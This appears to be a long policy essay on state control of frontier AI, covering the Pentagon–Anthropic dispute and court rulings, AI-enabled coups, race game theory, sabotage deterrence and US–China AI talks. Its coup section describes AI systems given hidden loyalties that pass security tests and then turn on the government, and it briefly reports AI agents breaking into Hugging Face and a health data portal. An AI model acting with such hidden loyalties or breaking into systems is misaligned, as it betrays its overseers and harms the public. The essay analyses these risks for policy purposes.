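These advantages are real, but they don't justify state control equally well. Agencies can warn Anthropic about the Rotterdam firm without taking over the model. An electoral mandate means little for decisions that voters never hear about. The power to compel is the only one of these advantages that a company cannot get from the government, and it also does the most harm when officials misuse it.

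### What AI could do to the checks on a ruler

Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project relies partly on generals refusing illegal orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could remove that protection. Anyone trying to seize power illegally needs soldiers to control the streets and officials to keep the state running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a coup would no longer require their cooperation.

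Davidson and colleagues think that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to carry out a coup, including in an established democracy. A president or military commander could replace his personnel with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could build a hidden loyalty into the systems it supplies, such as military robots that pass every security test and turn on the government once the army deploys them. Or a few senior people could keep exclusive access to the best AI for designing weapons, breaking into networks, planning and persuasion, and use it to gather power until they were strong enough to seize full control.

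Companies pose some of this danger too. An executive whose staff train the model can more easily build a hidden loyalty into it than a president can, but a president can more easily replace soldiers and civil servants. A secret state-run project could give one small group both opportunities.

The argument concerns AI that is more broadly capable than humans, and the models of 2026 could not staff an army. But much less capable AI could cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose an agency needs 300 analysts to run an illegal surveillance programme, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 95%. If a model lets ten people do the same work, the chance falls to about 10%. The figures are invented, but in general a ruler who needs fewer people has fewer who might object.

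Secrecy disables many of the remaining checks. Legislators, journalists and voters can't question a programme they don't know exists, and a hospital can't sue over a list it has never heard of. An employee who tells a newspaper about classified work may go to prison. Inspectors with security clearances, congressional committees and judges who read classified evidence in private can still act, but they usually depend on somebody inside to tell them where to look.

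Companies keep secrets too, and outsiders rarely know which employees could remove a model's safeguards. But police can search a company's offices, and a court can order it to hand over its records. Searching a government's offices or obtaining its records is much harder when that government controls the police and invokes national security. This is the best reason to worry more about a government's secret control of frontier AI than about a company's.

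### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested some of these checks. It began over mass surveillance and weapons that kill without a human decision, two uses of AI that could make a government less dependent on its people.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, though by early 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. While these limits were in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, as well as an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 the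 Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon's position is that Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Nobody would let a missile manufacturer veto targets. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also had a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, and a commander under fire cannot wait for the company to answer.

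Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. The government feared that Anthropic could quietly train its moral and political judgements into a future model. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it is different to supply a mission-critical system while keeping control over its lawful military uses, which leaves the Pentagon unsure what the system will do.

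Anthropic denied that it wanted a say in military decisions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The limits were only a contractual promise. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter a model or switch it off after delivery. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

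On surveillance, the government has the better democratic argument. If the law is out of date, Congress should change it, and a company's terms of service are a poor substitute. Until Congress does, "all lawful uses" lets the executive decide, possibly in secret, what an outdated law permits. On weapons, Anthropic has a stronger claim, because a supplier often knows better than its customer where a product fails.

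A company's refusal only weakly restrains a government that can buy from its competitors. Anthropic's refusal could not have stopped the Pentagon from doing either thing with another company's model. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal at about the time the department broke with Anthropic.

### Two courts and two laws

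At the same meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military business, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. Hegseth signed the formal findings on 3 March. The following morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

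Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts: a federal district court in California and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The table compares their rulings.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
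| What kind of interference | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Did Anthropic's conduct qualify? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government violate free speech? | Yes | No |
| Did it violate due process? | Yes | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael. He argued that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that it would hardly have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech.

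Judge Lin was not persuaded by the government's case, because the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years and first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining justification was its distrust of Anthropic. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. MeriTalk reports that her ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

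The D.C. Circuit applied a broader definition. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks a way of manipulating the product. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, although the two courts disagreed about free speech and due process.

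Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The majority defines a supply-chain risk so broadly that a defence secretary could probably find one in any leading American developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. But the ruling covers only the Pentagon's own systems and contractors' work for it, and a customer can normally stop buying a product it distrusts. The broad definition would be much more worrying if it let the government drive a company out of business.

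The Pentagon's fear of hidden behaviour is also reasonable. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Davidson and colleagues similarly worry that developers could build secret loyalties into military systems. Since any developer could do this, the fear is a good reason to test every supplier's models and buy from several companies, but not to single out the company that stated its restrictions openly.

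On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

The courts restrained the government, but in unusually favourable conditions. Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment on social media, and Anthropic could afford two lawsuits. Lin suspended the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. Even so, the company saw some of the documents behind the designation only because it had gone to court. If officials had quietly advised contractors to avoid Anthropic, it might have lost the same business with no decision to challenge.

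Judges may also be reluctant to intervene during a war. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active conflict. That is a reasonable way to weigh one company's revenue, but it leaves out the effect on other companies that might hesitate to criticise the government. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

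### Punishing companies that officials dislike

One objection to government control is that officials will use security powers against companies for reasons unrelated to security. Lin's ruling is the best evidence that this has already happened, but it is contested because the D.C. Circuit rejected the free-speech claim. Trump also gave reason to suspect political motives when he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in his announcement.

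The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the absence of published standards invites such abuse. The executive can take a model off the market without meeting any stated threshold, publishing its reasons or offering an appeal. A president could therefore punish a company whose product he considers biased and tell the public it was dangerous. Cato also says the company cannot get a court to scrutinise the decision. That is overstated, since both Anthropic and its customer Legion LegalTech sued, though Legion never got a ruling.

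Cato also reports that Emil Michael, now vice chair of the White House's task force on super intelligence, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". He may have meant only a company that refuses to fix a dangerous model, and using the power that way would be defensible. Cato worries about "jawboning", in which officials use informal threats to get companies to accept supposedly voluntary terms. The administration generally answers that companies cooperate voluntarily, but that is hard to believe when a company could lose its foreign customers by declining.

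Michael's role makes clear rules more important. He negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum that justified its designation, and publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex", as Rasser reports. An official can still judge a model correctly after insults like these, but outsiders can't tell whether he has unless they know the standard he applied.

Rasser accepts that an observer could see personal animosity behind the June order, but he does not rest his argument on it. He thinks that even if the government had good technical evidence, it needed a structured process for acting on it. He answers fears that a new agency would be politicised by arguing that an agency with a legal mandate would be less exposed to politics than the existing improvisation is.

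Companies can also abuse control over access, for instance by refusing a model to a competitor or a critic. The Stimson Center warns that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies as well as in US agencies. But a customer whom Anthropic turns away can usually try OpenAI, while a company refused by the Commerce Department has no equivalent agency to turn to. This difference would shrink if one company got so far ahead that its rivals' models were no longer real alternatives.

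### One project or several?

A government that wants more control could merge the leading laboratories into one project or supervise several. Hadshar and Davidson (2024) compared the two options in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, which they call a rough research note, and thought it very unclear which would be better.

A single project should be easier to protect because it gives spies fewer places to attack. Suppose five laboratories each have a 10% chance of losing their weights to a foreign intelligence service in a given year. If those chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one laboratory loses its weights, compared with 10% for a single laboratory with the same defences. But if the government helped each of the five cut its risk to 2%, the combined risk would be just under 10% without any merger. A single project might get even better protection,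 but it would also be the obvious target and would not necessarily employ fewer people who could leak.

Merging the laboratories would reduce racing among Western companies, so none would have to skip a safety test to beat another to market. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure how this would affect the race with China. Pooling chips might widen the American lead and so reduce the pressure to hurry, or the merger might prompt China to speed up. A merged project might not be faster either, since it would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas.

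Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising AI development would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power, but they describe this as very uncertain. They would rather improve whichever arrangement comes about than campaign for or against a merger. Having several projects puts more leaders in a position to try to seize power, but none of them has exclusive access to advanced AI. A rival with comparable AI could notice a hidden loyalty in another project's system or help resist a coup.

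The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would have gone differently under a single national project. Anthropic could refuse two uses of its model and stay in business, because it had other customers and the government had other suppliers. Researchers in a state-run project who objected to surveillance could resign, but the government would still have the model they had built, and the country would have no other frontier laboratory to hire them.

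## Does treating AI as a national-security asset make a race more dangerous?

A government that takes control of frontier models to protect itself may alarm rival governments. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. One state takes steps for its own safety, another finds them threatening and responds in kind, and both can end up less safe, even if neither wanted a conflict. A state that moves its best researchers to a guarded site to prevent theft looks much the same from abroad as one secretly building a weapon.

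American and Chinese export controls are a partial example. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that in December 2024, after President Biden expanded restrictions on selling chip technology to China, Beijing restricted exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and other minerals used in semiconductors and weapons. Observers widely saw this as retaliation. The two governments still describe the same measures in opposite ways. HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called his country's own laws defensive and the new American limits on renting chips abroad an attempt to suppress Chinese AI.

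The example fits only partly, because a pure security dilemma depends on each side misjudging the other's intentions. Washington restricts chips to keep its lead, and Beijing largely understands that. Retaliation isn't automatic either. The ministry threatened countermeasures after the American rule of 16 November, but eight days later it extended its suspension of the mineral ban until late January, roughly in line with a trade truce that both countries want to preserve.

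### A game with two players

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose either to race to build the most powerful AI or to hold back. In the table, A's payoff comes first and higher numbers are better. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

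Now suppose that a state racing alone might lose control of the AI it builds, and that this risk cuts its payoff from 4 to 2.5.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) to A on average, and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. An official who thinks the chances are even should still race, although both countries would be better off if neither did.

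The result depends on the numbers. The danger of losing control presumably remains when both states race. If it lowers A's payoff in that case from 2 to 1.5, A needs only to think that B is more likely than not to hold back. But a rival's runaway system could also harm the state that held back. If that lowers A's payoff for being left behind from 1 to 0.5, the probability A must assign to B holding back rises to two-thirds again.

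People who want their country to race and those who want it to hold back mostly disagree about which of these tables describes the world. Each leader's beliefs also matter. If A's leader fears losing control but B's leader doesn't, B still expects 4 from racing alone, so it will race, and A's best reply is to race as well.

### Why the reasons for racing may be reasons against it

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states face something like the second game, which they call a trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, they assume, as the case for racing does, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They then ask what a rival would do.

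A decisive advantage would have to include the power to disable a rival's nuclear weapons, since a state that could still retaliate would not be defenceless. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose that ability would have good reason to stop the project before it finished. Rather than wait, it might launch a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, hoping that the resulting war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without running this risk. The rival might not understand what superintelligence can do, which contradicts the second assumption. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, in which case an American victory is far from certain.

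Their argument about losing control has the same structure. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up, so the advantage would be decisive only if capabilities jumped very quickly. Developers are also most likely to lose control during such a jump. And a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it.

This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who holds both assumptions, but a much weaker one to an official who only wants American companies to stay ahead in ordinary commercial and military AI. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But its rivals may not be able to tell which it is doing. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could, because a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian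 AI. That seems doubtful in 2026, when the companies closest to building such a system are selling their frontier models to the public.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper is not quite independent of *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), because the philosopher Leonard Dung worked on both.

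Rendall and colleagues describe further ways a race could lead to war. AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and governments can measure its capabilities only imprecisely, so two governments might each conclude that they would win. Military AI would also leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a government that feared for its nuclear forces might automate the decision to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of that decision.

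Some analysts are less worried. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Rendall and colleagues answer that a mistaken fear of a first strike can still make a government quick to attack.

Espionage complicates the argument that the state should guard model weights. If China can steal whatever American laboratories build, it has less reason to attack them. Better security would make an American lead last longer, which is what its supporters want and what would most alarm Beijing. Guarding the weights is therefore less purely defensive than it looks from Washington, though they still need protection because criminals would steal them too.

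### Talking about a race

In the second game, each side holds back only while it thinks the other is fairly likely to do the same, so talk of winning a race can do harm even if nobody has started one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about such rhetoric in 2018, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. Rendall and colleagues say that a narrative has taken hold in the United States that a race is already under way, and quote Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Zuckerberg's support for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei, who has written that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

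A Chinese official who reads these statements could reasonably become less confident that the United States will hold back. With the numbers in the second table, a fall in that confidence from 80% to 60% is enough to make holding back the worse choice for China.

How much this happens in practice is unclear. Much of the American talk about China is aimed at other Americans, as the dispute over the June order showed, and Chinese officials presumably know that. They can also look at chip purchases, data centres and budgets, which are more informative than slogans, so politer language would not reassure them much if the spending stayed the same.

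### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states discourage a race by threatening sabotage, which doesn't require them to trust one another. If one state made a bid for dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, for instance with a cyberattack, and because every state would expect this, none would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

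In the game, the threat of sabotage lowers the payoff for racing alone, just as the fear of losing control does. Unlike that fear, it can deter even a leader who is sure he can control whatever he builds, as long as he believes his rivals would notice the project and be able to stop it.

Both beliefs are open to doubt. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds, so a government must judge from outside how close the project is to success. The imprecise measurements that Rendall and colleagues describe make this very difficult. A large training run for a commercial model might look like a bid for dominance. The government could start a conflict over a project that posed no threat, or wait until it was too late to sabotage one that did.

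The threat of sabotage also gives each state a reason to hide its project, spread it over many sites and defend it better. A state that took over its laboratories would probably do this anyway to keep out spies. The more it succeeded, the less its rivals could rely on sabotage. Destroying a data centre may also achieve little if the developer has copied the weights elsewhere.

No one can be sure that a limited attack would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman describe why a rival might expect it to, but the victim would also have to see the attack as limited. States that expect sabotage may see it where there is none. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese AI company instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether the break-in was an accident or an attack.

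Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that rivals will consider sabotage even if no one proposes it as a policy, so they should agree on when it would be justified. That is a good argument for talking to China, but it gives less support to relying on sabotage to keep the peace.

### Would China race anyway?

The usual reply is that China will race whatever the United States does, so holding back would achieve nothing and lower the American payoff from 2 to 1. If China would race anyway, American controls can't be what provokes it. But the risk of losing control of AI still grows when both sides hurry.

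China's public statements don't support the reply. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi told Trump on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". But this is weak evidence, since a leader who was secretly racing would say the same thing.

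China's behavior is more informative, though also ambiguous. Its companies publish the weights of very capable models, which a state would not allow if it wanted to keep its best work from its rival. But companies that are behind have a commercial reason to publish, and the state could keep something better for itself.

Chip purchases are similarly hard to interpret. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia processor that Chinese buyers can get under American licences, and Treasury Secretary Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If China were racing desperately, it would probably buy every good chip it could, but it might well prefer not to depend on its rival if it were preparing for a long contest. Bessent also said the Chinese chips were probably many years behind,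 but his government restricts the sales, so he has an interest in saying that the restrictions work.

China competes in AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that its armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act faster than their adversaries (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Faster decisions would make a crisis more dangerous, but they don't require superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The public evidence is consistent with this but can't rule out a secret programme. China's aims could also change, because they may depend on what it thinks the United States is doing.

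American officials who assume that China is already racing may therefore cause the race they fear if they are wrong, a risk they tend to leave out of their argument. If they wrongly assume that China is showing restraint, the United States may fall behind. That second mistake is easier to correct, because a country with most of the world's best chips can speed up later but can't easily persuade a rival to stop once both have started.

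### What have the talks with China produced?

Some critics of the national-security framing suggest that governments cannot cooperate on AI if they see it as a security asset. The United States and China tested that claim in the autumn of 2026.

On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip export controls. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two countries' first dialogue on AI during the same round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

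The governments announced the results at the end of that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". The two countries would discuss risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). But the White House gave no date for opening the incident channel, and it was unclear which kinds of incident it would cover or what information the countries would exchange (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

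In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to handle the reports. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted in the article, gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Trump administration may find it difficult to require companies to report incidents, because it has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

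On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Such an exchange would be more ambitious than an alert channel. Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

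Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". Such an agreement would go beyond the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes it. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI without naming any limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Bessent's account is so far the only evidence that the understanding covers military decisions in general.

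The two sides scheduled the second round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place or what it achieved.

A security framing therefore doesn't rule out cooperation. The United States and China both treat AI as a strategic asset, yet they agreed to talks, and fear of a dangerous accident gave them a subject. But the framing does seem to limit what they can agree on. The September proposal left out American chip controls, the measures China objects to most. Washington tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September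 results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

An alert channel would make either government less likely to mistake an accident for sabotage. It would do little to show either side that the other is holding back, because neither has agreed to limit what it builds or to let the other check. But the channel could build some trust if the governments used it even when that was embarrassing. Australia says an OpenAI agent has already breached a government health data portal there. If the next such agent turns up on a Chinese server, Beijing will be able to judge Washington's openness by whether it reports the incident first.

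## Which forms of control can the security argument support?

Officials can be right that a model is dangerous and still choose a bad way of controlling it. Forms of control differ in the power they give the state, the harm they do and the room they leave for abuse, so each needs its own justification. Rita Floyd argues in *The Morality of Security* (2019) that securitization is sometimes permissible, and sets out conditions for it. Her conditions are a good starting point for deciding which powers the threat from frontier AI can justify.

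### A test for exceptional measures

Floyd adapts her conditions from just war theory, and five of them matter most here. The threat must be real and serious enough to endanger the survival of whatever is threatened, and that must be worth protecting. Whoever takes the exceptional measure must sincerely intend to protect it. They must also have good reason to expect more benefit than harm, and a reasonable chance of success.

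When a government restricts people's freedom, courts often also require it to use the mildest measure that would work and to allow independent review of its decision.

The first condition excludes some popular arguments. An engineered pandemic or a long failure of the power grid could threaten a society's survival, but a rival developing a better chatbot would not. Anyone who wants exceptional measures to preserve America's lead therefore has to show, as Aschenbrenner tries to, that losing it would be catastrophic. Officials' sincerity is harder to judge because nobody can observe their motives. But outsiders can check whether officials' actions match their warnings and whether officials treat similar models from different companies alike.

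Floyd's conditions apply only to exceptional measures. A Commerce Secretary who imposes a testing requirement overnight by letter needs an emergency to justify it, whereas Congress could pass the same requirement into law without one. The Secretary's case is also stronger in the first weeks than a year later, when Congress has had time to write a law.

To weigh the benefits of shutting down a model against the harm, officials have to estimate what attackers would do without it. Suppose a shutdown would cost the model's users $2 billion and a successful cyberattack would cost $50 billion. The shutdown is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a successful attack by more than 4 percentage points. If the chance is 10% with the model available and attackers have no alternative, the shutdown eliminates the risk and is easily justified. But if they would still succeed seven times out of ten with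 another model, the shutdown cuts the chance by only 3 points and does more harm than good.

Cutting the chance of a $5 trillion pandemic by 1 in 2,500 would be enough to justify a control that costs $2 billion. These figures are invented, but they show why the risk of a pandemic can justify stricter control than the risk of a cyberattack, even if the cyberattack is much more likely.

### The test applied to the ladder

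The table applies the test to the seven forms of control.

| Form of control | Threat it addresses | How long it helps | Cost to defenders | Opening for abuse | Can the security argument support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Dangers the developer missed | Until a developer declines | A short delay | Officials can punish companies that decline | Yes, if the rules are public |
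| A say over early users | Leaks through a chosen partner | Until an equally good open model appears | Slower repairs if the list is short | Officials can favour friends | Only as a power to object to particular applicants |
| Mandatory testing with power to block | Misuse of domestic models, and accidents | As long as the tests keep up | Delay, and the loss of models that fail | Officials can fail a company they dislike | Yes, under a statute with court review |
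| Licensing | The same dangers, including in training if the licence covers it | As long as officials enforce it | Longer delays and fewer developers | Officials can threaten to withdraw a licence | Not yet for hacking, possibly for biology |
| Export control | Foreign access to weights and chips | Until rivals make their own | Allies may lose defensive tools | A letter can take effect before any review | Yes for weights and chips, rarely for hosted use |
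| Part ownership | None directly | Not applicable | None directly | The state can favour companies it owns | No |
| State-run project | Theft of weights and research | Until a rival catches up | High if the state keeps the model to itself | A small group controls the best models | Not on present evidence |

One form of control is a say over who gets early access to a model. There is a real threat if, for example, a foreign intelligence service controls one of the applicants, but officials can usually deal with it by telling the developer what they know. If the developer ignores them, a power to reject that applicant is justified, provided that a judge can look at the evidence. The threat doesn't justify letting officials choose all the early users. That wouldn't keep out any more spies, and it would let officials exclude a bank, for example, because its chairman had criticised the president.

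The security argument supports mandatory testing more strongly, because testing can uncover a dangerous ability whether a hostile group would misuse it or the model would use it by accident, and because it treats a Danish hospital and an American one alike. The main drawback is delay. Rasser thinks it would be small because a 30-day review would mostly run alongside tests that developers already do.

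Testing reaches only some of the dangerous models, though. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), co-wrote a study of how a large terrorist attack using AI might happen. He expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He says developers of closed models already have good tools against misuse, such as filters and user monitoring. An American testing law could require those tools at every American company, but it could not stop Z.ai from publishing a model in China.

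The June export-control letter to Anthropic fails both legal tests, because officials could have withdrawn Fable 5 alone and no court reviewed the letter while it was in force. It is also doubtful that the letter did more good than harm. Controlling only the weights is easier to justify, because foreign customers of a hosted model lose nothing.

Licensing differs from testing mainly because it keeps a model unreleased until officials approve it, while testing requires them to act to stop a release. Blocking release by default may be reasonable for a model that could help design a pandemic, where a single mistake could kill millions. For hacking, a licence that arrives three months late could leave defenders without a tool while attackers' open models catch up.

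### What happens if nobody decides?

Several proposals from 2026 would let the state block models. They differ most in what happens when officials are slow or unsure.

Rasser would have Congress build an independent agency around CAISI. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. If someone reported an acute threat, it would have 72 hours to check the claim. He thinks this is feasible because the agency would already have tested the model. It could then order a temporary remedy, which would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. Courts could review its orders.

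The remedies would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and monitoring, while a dangerous ability with safeguards that people could bypass would justify temporary restrictions. Only an acute threat to national security would trigger an emergency order. In June, Amazon's discovery would probably have led to a repair while Fable 5 stayed online. AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak might have justified restricting the model. Officials would have had to say which finding they were relying on.

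This answers most of the Cato Institute's complaint that officials can remove a model without a stated threshold, reasons or an appeal. It is less convincing to people who expect the White House to control the agency. Rasser agrees that CAISI is vulnerable to political pressure today, and proposes fixed, staggered terms for its leaders, protected funding and a date by which Congress must renew the agency. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Fixed terms would make it harder to dismiss an official who refuses such a request, but the White House could still make one.

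CAISI's limited resources are another difficulty. Rasser says it has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year.

Anthropic's proposal would leave fewer decisions to officials. Amodei argued in June for third-party tests and government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic has since turned its proposals into a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

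The judge could act only on a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. In June, Commerce would have had to explain how a technique that exposed a few minor, known flaws could cause harm on that scale. AISI's findings might have been enough to do this, but Amazon's alone probably would not have been.

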